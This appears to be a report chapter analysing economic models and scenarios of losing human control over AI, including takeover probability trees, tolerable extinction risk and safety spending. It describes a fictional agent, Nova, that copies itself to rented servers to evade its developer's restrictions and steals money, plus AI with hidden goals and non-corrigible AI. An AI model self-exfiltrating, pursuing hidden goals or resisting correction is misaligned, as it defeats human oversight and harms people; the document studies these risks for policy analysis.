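Written scenarios can include a loss of control without an equation for it. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios, several with two alternative endings. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains another five for officials to test their policies against. It lists six critical uncertainties, one of which includes whether AI will stay controllable.

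| Source | Scenario or ending | Control | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Licensed Utopia | A treaty and better safety techniques keep AI under human control | Growth of 4–5% a year in rich countries, then 7% worldwide |
| Özcan and colleagues | Silicon Blackmail | Three companies limit what governments dare to decide | US growth about one point higher by 2028 |
| Özcan and colleagues | Hot War | Automated military systems retaliate within seconds | War over Taiwan |
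| Government Office for Science | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks | Growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s |
| Government Office for Science | Transformation Economy | People approve major decisions but override AI less and less | Unemployment cancels most of the gains |
| Government Office for Science | Take-Off | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems | Substantial growth |

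In Licensed Utopia, a user tells an AI agent called Nova in late 2027 to make quick profits by trading cryptocurrency. Nova works out that it could do this better without its developer's restrictions, so it copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through scams. The developer and the US military shut it down. Governments then restrict the release of new models, and relax the restrictions as researchers learn to detect deception. Fast growth comes only after that, whereas in Sytsma's Agent World safety requires no time or resources.

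Part of the story came true early, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The resemblance makes that part more believable, but it is not evidence for the story's claims about treaties or growth.

In Silicon Blackmail, people lose collective control to the people who run AI companies. When the European Union tries to restrict how these companies use data, they threaten to reduce their services or leave, and European businesses depend on them too much for the EU to risk it. Elections continue and parliaments keep their formal authority, but they avoid passing laws that the companies might punish. A growth model would not show this loss of control, since the companies keep supplying their services and GDP keeps rising.

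Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy come closest to a controlled comparison. The Government Office for Science gives AI the same capability in both, 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, most of that involvement ends, many people lose their jobs, and falling demand cancels most of the benefits. This reverses Sytsma's result, in which more autonomy nearly always brings more growth. But the two British scenarios also differ in how many companies lead the market and how much profit leaves the country, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of control.

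A gradual loss of control is also easy to miss in the scores. Transformation Economy gets 4 out of 5 for security, which covers whether AI remains under human control. Yet people in that scenario gradually lose influence over decisions because they override AI less and less. This loss appears under labour displacement instead, so an official who looked only at the security score would conclude that human control was largely intact.

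In Take-Off, the economy grows substantially while AI systems have hidden goals and much power. An economist who saw only the 2030 GDP figures might mistake it for Agent World. High growth is therefore poor evidence that people are still in control, at least until the systems act on their goals.

The growth figures in these stories deserve less weight than a model's results, because readers can't trace them to stated assumptions. In the Agent Economy, another ending by Özcan and colleagues, AI does about 40 per cent of American cognitive work by 2029, and growth reaches rates last seen during the internet boom. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario has only slightly more automation but 15 per cent growth, and readers can check and dispute the equations that produce that figure. The stories are more useful for finding possibilities that the equations exclude.

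### Whether a growth model could include control

Sytsma gives a reasonable defence of leaving control out. How much agents could produce and whether people can align them are separate questions, so economists can work out the benefits first and let others weigh them against the risks. If nobody can align the agents, the case for Tool World is stronger.

In Sytsma's simulations, the largest gains come where people do the smallest share of the work. By 2045, economies in which agents make up at least 90 per cent of researchers are growing 25 or more percentage points faster per year than Tool World. Where agents make up less than a quarter, the gain is marginal. If the risk of losing control rises as people do less of the work, it is highest in the runs that raise the average most, and one cannot account for it by subtracting the same expected loss from every run.

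Including control need not make the mathematics much harder either. Suppose that the law allows only supervised agents and that each worker can supervise at most *m* of them. The number of agents then can't exceed *mL*, and once it reaches that limit, Agent World's equation becomes

*Y* = *K*^α [(1 + ω*m*)*AL*]^(1−α)

The growth of the human population holds the economy back again, as in Tool World, but output is higher by a factor of (1 + ω*m*)^0.65. If each worker supervises six agents and each agent is as productive as a person, the factor is

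7^0.65 ≈ 3.5

Even without extra capital or research, this supervised economy would be about as far ahead of Tool World in 2045 as the average Agent World is. It would need enough hardware for six agents per worker by then, and its lead would be a one-time gain rather than permanently faster growth. If each worker could supervise only one agent, the factor would be about 1.6. The number of agents a person can supervise may therefore matter as much as how good the agents are, but neither of Sytsma's worlds includes it.

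Nobody has measured *m* for the economy as a whole, but that is a weak reason to omit it. Sytsma calls three of his own parameters, including the takeoff year, "pure speculation" and tries a range of values for them. He could do the same with a limit on supervision.

The defence is more convincing when applied to the period after AI had taken over the most important decisions. A growth model of that period would need to specify the AI's goals and what it left for people, and no past data could help with either. The defence is also convincing for narrow questions over short periods, such as how many office workers might be unemployed in 2030 if firms adopt AI at a given speed.

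Sytsma states repeatedly that Agent World assumes safe AI, so people who read the whole report can allow for that assumption. A finance minister who hears only that agents would make the economy "nearly four times larger" would not know that the figure depends on it.

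## Economic models that put a price on losing control

A finance minister considering how much AI agents could add to the economy should also ask how likely people are to lose control of them and how much harm that would do. Growiec and Prettner model growth and loss of control together. They define a takeover as a situation in which AI makes the most important decisions and people can't intervene. They ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept for the growth that a takeover could bring.

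### Four steps to catastrophe

The model is a tree with four branching points. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

- *p*₁: transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- *p*₂: AI takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: the AI's goals are incompatible with human welfare from the start.
- *p*₄: the goals are compatible at first, but the AI is not corrigible, so nobody can adjust them later.

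For example, an AI that is not corrigible might go on expanding production after people discover that one of its pollutants is deadly. Growiec and Prettner use "doom" for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and its probability is

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If every step has a probability of 0.5, the total is 0.125 + 0.0625, or 18.75 per cent. If the chance of a takeover falls to 0.1 and the other probabilities stay at 0.5, the total is 0.025 + 0.0125, or 3.75 per cent.

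The good result of a takeover, which they call cornucopia, is an economy that grows extremely fast for everyone's benefit. Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, gives its probability as *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄). With the other three values at 0.5, the chance of a takeover changes the outcomes as follows:

| Chance of takeover (*p*₂) | No transformative AI, or no takeover | Cornucopia | Doom |
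|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 1.25% | 3.75% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Doom is three times as likely as cornucopia in every row, so preventing takeovers reduces the chance of both. Whether a takeover is a good gamble depends on *p*₃ and *p*₄.

As with the survey answers, similar probabilities of doom can reflect very different expectations. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, transformative AI is certain, the probability of a takeover (*p*₂) is 0.3, *p*₃ is 0.3 and *p*₄ is 0.5. The chance of doom is then 20 per cent and that of cornucopia about 10 per cent. In another, *p*₂ is 0.8 but *p*₃ and *p*₄ are each only 0.1. The chance of doom is similar, at 15 per cent, but that of cornucopia is 65 per cent.

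### Do human decisions hold back growth?

Growiec and Prettner expect explosive growth only after AI takes over. An economy needs people or machines to manage companies, govern countries and command armies, and people do these things slowly. If AI speeds up everything else, human decisions become the bottleneck. Suppose a company needs 90 days of work and 10 days of human decisions to build a factory. Even if AI cuts the 90 days of work to zero, the company can build factories only ten times as fast, and further progress in AI won't speed it up.

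In their equations, output requires physical action and instructions. The supply of instructions, *S*, depends on whether people remain essential:

AI can replace people: *S* = *A*(*hN* + ψχ*K*)

People remain essential: *S* ≈ γ*AhN*

*A* is the level of technology, *N* the number of people and *h* their skill. *K* is the stock of machines, χ is the fraction of that stock that is computing hardware, ψ is the efficiency of the algorithms and γ is a constant. If AI can replace people, instructions grow with the stock of computers, perhaps by 20 to 30 per cent a year. Otherwise they can grow only as fast as technology, skill and population allow.

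The equations give good reason to think that people can't approve every step of an economy that grows by 30 per cent a year, but weaker reason to think that people have to give up the power to intervene. One human decision can cover any amount of output. For example, a parliament can pass a tax law that still applies after the economy has doubled, and a board can set spending limits for its AI agents.

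Stopping to check need not slow growth much either. If an economy that grows by 30 per cent a year halted for one month in every twelve so that people could review it, it would still grow by about 27 per cent a year. However, the competition argument applies here too, because a rival that skipped the review would be almost twice as rich after thirty years. A month might also be far too short to understand what the machines had done in the other eleven.

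The premise therefore depends on how quickly supervision can improve. If better tools let each person supervise twice as many agents every three years, the number of supervised agents could grow by 26 per cent a year, about as fast as Growiec and Prettner expect computing to grow. Explosive growth would then be possible without a takeover. But it is doubtful that someone supervising thousands of agents controls them in any useful sense, given how few of the flagged transcripts at Anthropic reached a human.

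Sytsma's Agent World can't show whether people would stay in control, because its equations would be the same whether or not people could stop the agents. In Growiec and Prettner's tree, its fastest runs would come after an AI takeover, where there is a chance of doom. But Agent World grows by 5.8 per cent a year on average, a much slower rate that might be possible with agents people can still overrule.

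### Is AI harmless while people stay in control?

The tree includes existential risk from AI only if there is a takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and that the total risk is therefore higher than their figures. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a data centre full of AI experts in biochemistry that invents a virus ten times as deadly as smallpox because its operator wants one.

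An extra term can represent this danger. Let *q* be the chance of a comparable catastrophe when transformative AI exists but has not taken over:

additional risk = *p*₁(1 − *p*₂)*q*

Suppose *q* is 5 per cent, an invented figure. With the other values at 0.5, the total risk is 20 per cent instead of 18.75. If *p*₂ falls to 0.1, the total is 6 per cent instead of 3.75. *q* adds more to the total in this second case because transformative AI is more likely to remain in human hands.

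Keeping people in control could increase the risk of doom. If *p*₃ and *p*₄ were only 0.01 each, a takeover would lead to doom about 2 per cent of the time, less often than human control would if *q* were 5 per cent. An AI in charge might also reduce other dangers, such as by enforcing nuclear disarmament, though Growiec and Prettner point out that it could just as well design pathogens or escalate a nuclear conflict. Anyone who thinks the probabilities are this low has a reason to welcome a takeover, but would need strong evidence, because people could not reverse the takeover if the estimates were wrong.

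The branch without a takeover also includes the case where an AI perfectly obeys five people. The tree assigns no loss to that case, although everyone else has lost control.

### How much risk is worth taking

The planner compares two futures. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year and people are safe. With one, humanity dies out immediately with probability *p*₃ or else enjoys growth of 30 per cent a year forever. The planner measures the benefit of consumption *C* as

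*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ is risk aversion, which also describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death counts as zero. Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic, and the formula then becomes 2 × (1 − 1/√*C*). However rich people get, the benefit never exceeds 2.

The planner also discounts the future at a rate ρ, here 3 per cent a year. Adding up the benefits over all future years for an economy that starts at *C*₀ and grows at rate *g* gives total welfare:

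*W* = 2 × [1/ρ − 1/(√*C*₀ × (ρ + *g*/2))]

Let *W*₀ be welfare without a takeover and *W*ₐ welfare in cornucopia. The gamble is worth (1 − *p*₃)*W*ₐ, because extinction is worth nothing. The planner is indifferent when this equals *W*₀, so the highest tolerable risk is

*p*₃ = 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ

In Growiec and Prettner's table of results, the highest risk the planner would accept in exchange for cornucopia is 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent, so the planner would refuse it at a risk of 1 in 300. (One sentence in the paper misprints the figure as 0.0028 per cent, but the later discussion has 0.28.)

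#### Why the tolerable risk is so low

This result depends heavily on *C*₀. Growiec and Prettner say that they use today's consumption but don't state the number. Solving the formula backwards shows that it must be about 47,000, and the same value reproduces their results for a risk aversion of 1 and 2:

1 − 66.429/66.615 ≈ 0.0028

Consumption in the model is a multiple of the minimum people need to survive. The number 47,000 looks like yearly consumption in dollars in a rich country, which would put the minimum at one dollar a year. On this scale, people today already have 99.5 per cent of the greatest benefit that consumption could bring. Cornucopia can add only the remaining 0.5 per cent, so hardly any risk is worth taking for it.

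A starting value of 50 seems more plausible. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, which are not much above what most people in history had. With 50 in place of 47,000, the same formula gives a tolerable risk of about 8.8 per cent, 31 times the published figure. The second row of this table is new arithmetic with their formula and does not appear in their paper:

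| Today's consumption, as a multiple of the minimum | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 1.5 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 (reproduces the published results) | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 68% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

The choice of units also affects how long a delay before extinction the planner would require. Growiec and Prettner calculate that if a takeover were certain to end in extinction, the planner would accept it only if extinction came at least 196 years later. With a starting value of 50, the minimum falls to 82 years.

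Risk aversion matters even more than the starting value. At a risk aversion of 1, the benefit of consumption has no upper limit, and the planner accepts a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction. In February 2026, Growiec's slides used a baseline risk aversion of 2 and put the tolerable risk at one in a hundred thousand. By April, the baseline was 1.5 and the tolerable risk was more than 200 times as high. Expected growth matters far less. At a risk aversion of 1.5, increasing growth after a takeover from 10 to 40 per cent a year raises the tolerable risk only from 0.18 to 0.30 per cent.

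It therefore matters whose risk aversion counts. With a risk aversion of 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for growth of 30 per cent. Growiec and Prettner fear that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies who are unusually willing to take risks might make this choice for everyone. Society could then lose control of the most important decision about AI to this small group, even if no AI had yet taken over.

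#### What the 0.28 per cent applies to

The tolerable risk is the chance of doom once a takeover happens, but Growiec and Prettner compare it with experts' overall estimates of doom, which also account for the chance that no takeover occurs. In one of their illustrations, *p*₁ is 0.2 and the other three values are 0.1, so a takeover would lead to doom 19 per cent of the time. Even the more relaxed planner, with a starting value of 50 and a risk aversion of 1.5, would refuse that risk. The overall chance of doom in the same illustration is 0.38 per cent, which seems close to tolerable only because a takeover is unlikely.

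The comparison also makes human control look worse than it should. When describing the tree, Growiec and Prettner say that transformative AI would speed up growth somewhat even without a takeover, but their welfare calculation sets growth without a takeover at 1.75 per cent, an estimate from historical data. If AI under human control could raise growth to 5 per cent, there would be less to gain from risking a takeover, and the tolerable risk would fall from 0.28 to 0.17 per cent, or from 8.8 to 5.5 per cent with a starting value of 50.

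At a discount rate of 3 per cent, welfare 50 years from now has 22 per cent of the weight of welfare today. The planner would therefore accept a 1.2 per cent chance that a non-corrigible AI causes extinction after 50 years, about four times the tolerable risk of immediate extinction. People born later might object that their welfare is given less weight.

### Growth against years of life

Jones avoids the problem of units by starting from the value Americans appear to put on their lives. He estimates a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's baseline implies about 430 years. With Jones's value of six, the acceptable risk under their formula would be about 16 per cent.

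In his first model, society decides how many years to use an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He says the risk figures are made up. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a 1 per cent risk of losing it is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, so it is worth the risk. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

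How soon society should stop using advanced AI depends on its risk aversion. With risk aversion of 1, it should stop once consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, it should stop after a rise of 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the cost of that risk is 12 per cent of a year's consumption, and society should never start.

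The model assumes that people can use a dangerous AI for 40 years and then switch it off. Growiec and Prettner instead assume that a takeover is irreversible because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones, which would make a stopping rule useless. Jones's second model doesn't need a stopping rule, because all the risk comes when society adopts the AI. In that model, at a risk aversion of 2, growth of 10 per cent would justify a 4.9 per cent chance of extinction, and even infinite consumption would justify only 7.1 per cent.

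Longer lives change the result much more than wealth does. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, the tolerable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the gain does not shrink as people get richer.

Growiec and Prettner reply that the risk from AI is far larger than the other extinction risks it might remove, such as pandemics and asteroids. This does not answer the point about cures for cancer, which would save people who would otherwise die even if humanity survived. Their better argument is that a species can replace individuals who die but can't recover from extinction, so humanity should be more careful with its survival than a person is with their own. Jones notes that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everybody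 dies, and that many people would not. If the chance of extinction is worse, his 29 per cent is too high.

His model also shows why a group might struggle to agree on whether to use the AI. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years. With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the poorer person would want to use the AI and the richer one would not, though both would die if the gamble failed.

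### How much to spend on safety

If AI development continues anyway, a government can still pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate that at a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. This figure is the value of removing the risk completely. Nobody knows whether any amount of money could do that, so the figure is not a budget.

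Jones includes the effectiveness of spending. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one per cent. For a rough estimate, Jones uses an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1 per cent risk of extinction. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, or 180 times a person's yearly consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 per cent by 180 gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP. For comparison, he notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent.

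His full model gives higher figures. In the baseline, the 1 per cent risk comes at the end of ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, or 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent. These figures count only people already alive. However, the estimates of how well spending works are guesses, and if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero.

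The model has no separate step for an AI takeover. A 1 per cent risk leads to the same budget whether it comes from a terrorist with an obedient AI or from an AI that nobody can stop. The money would have to go to quite different things, because controls on virus laboratories won't help people take back a decision from an AI, and research on switching off AI agents won't stop a terrorist who wants them to keep running.

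### Waiting to learn

Planners who don't know how dangerous AI is might do better to wait until they know. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose many sectors can adopt a new technology at different times while society gradually learns about the risk of misuse. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. Gans (2024) describes this as a precautionary motive for delay.

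They also conclude that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the potential damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity. Suppose, as a simplified example, that AI would bring hospitals a gain of 10 this year, with a 20 per cent chance that a hidden flaw will cause damage next year. Hospitals that adopt it now can't withdraw in time, but those that wait a year will find out whether the flaw exists. If the damage would be 40, the expected loss is 8, which is less than the gain, so adopting now is worthwhile. If AI becomes twice as productive by next year and the damage doubles to 80, the expected loss is 16, which is more than this year's gain, so the hospitals should wait.

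Companies adopt AI at the wrong pace when they don't bear all the damage they cause. Applying the same rule to every sector would help, but *Regulating Transformative Technologies* concludes that it would generally not be enough. With sector-specific rules, a regulator might, for example, allow AI in film editing years before allowing it in the power grid.

The argument for learning by waiting is hard to reconcile with the possibility of a takeover. Growiec and Prettner argue that people must get the AI's goals right on the first critical attempt, because an AI in charge would not let them correct it. Both views can hold if society learns from systems it can still stop, as developers did from the incidents of 2026. But lessons from weaker systems may not apply to one capable of taking over, and waiting is useful only if the regulator can make everyone wait.

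| | Danger | Human control | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | Extinction or permanent disempowerment after a takeover | A separate step; keeping control prevents both doom and explosive growth | Tolerable risk of 0.28% at a risk aversion of 1.5 |
| Jones on growth | Extinction when society uses AI | People can choose whether to use AI, and in one model when to stop | Tolerable risk of 4.9% at a risk aversion of 2, or 29% if AI halves the death rate |
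| Jones on safety spending | Extinction from misuse or from AI itself | No separate step | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Damage from misuse | Regulators can slow adoption | Adopt slowly at first, then faster |

### What a scenario analyst should state

Anyone who publishes an economic scenario of advanced AI should say who makes the main decisions in it. "People remain in control" is too vague, because it could mean a parliament, shareholders or five executives. They should name the decisions that AI makes, such as how much an economy invests in computing, and who can overrule it.

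The scenario should also specify whether those people could reverse the decisions, how long this would take and what they would need. In Growiec and Prettner's tree, a takeover is permanent. If people regained control early enough in one case out of five, the chance of doom would fall from 18.75 to 15 per cent. An analyst who counts on such a recovery should explain who would still have the skills to achieve it.

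Finally, the analyst should show how the results change with *p*₂. Suppose that *p*₁ is 0.5 over the next ten years, that *p*₃ and *p*₄ are 0.1, and that every kind of doom means extinction at the end of those ten years. These values are invented, but putting the resulting risk into Jones's baseline model shows how much can depend on the chance of a takeover:

| Chance of takeover (*p*₂) | Chance of extinction | Best spending on safety |
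|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95% | About 15% of GDP a year |
| 0.05 | 0.48% | About 8% of GDP a year |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | Nothing |

No survey or experiment can yet distinguish a *p*₂ of 0.02 from one of 0.1, so a scenario that gives only one of these rows leaves out most of the uncertainty.

The analyst also has to explain what would make *p*₂ fall, because the other probabilities may change with it. Suppose that *p*₂, the probability of a takeover, is 0.5, made up of 0.4 for people handing over power and 0.1 for an AI seizing it. People would probably test an AI before handing over power, so let *p*₃ be 0.4 after a handover and 0.9 after a seizure, giving an average of 0.5 across all takeovers. If a treaty stops all voluntary handovers, *p*₂ falls to 0.1, but *p*₃ rises to 0.9 because only seizures are left. With *p*₁ and *p*₄ still at 0.5, the chance of doom is then 4.75 per cent, compared with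 3.75 per cent if only *p*₂ had changed.
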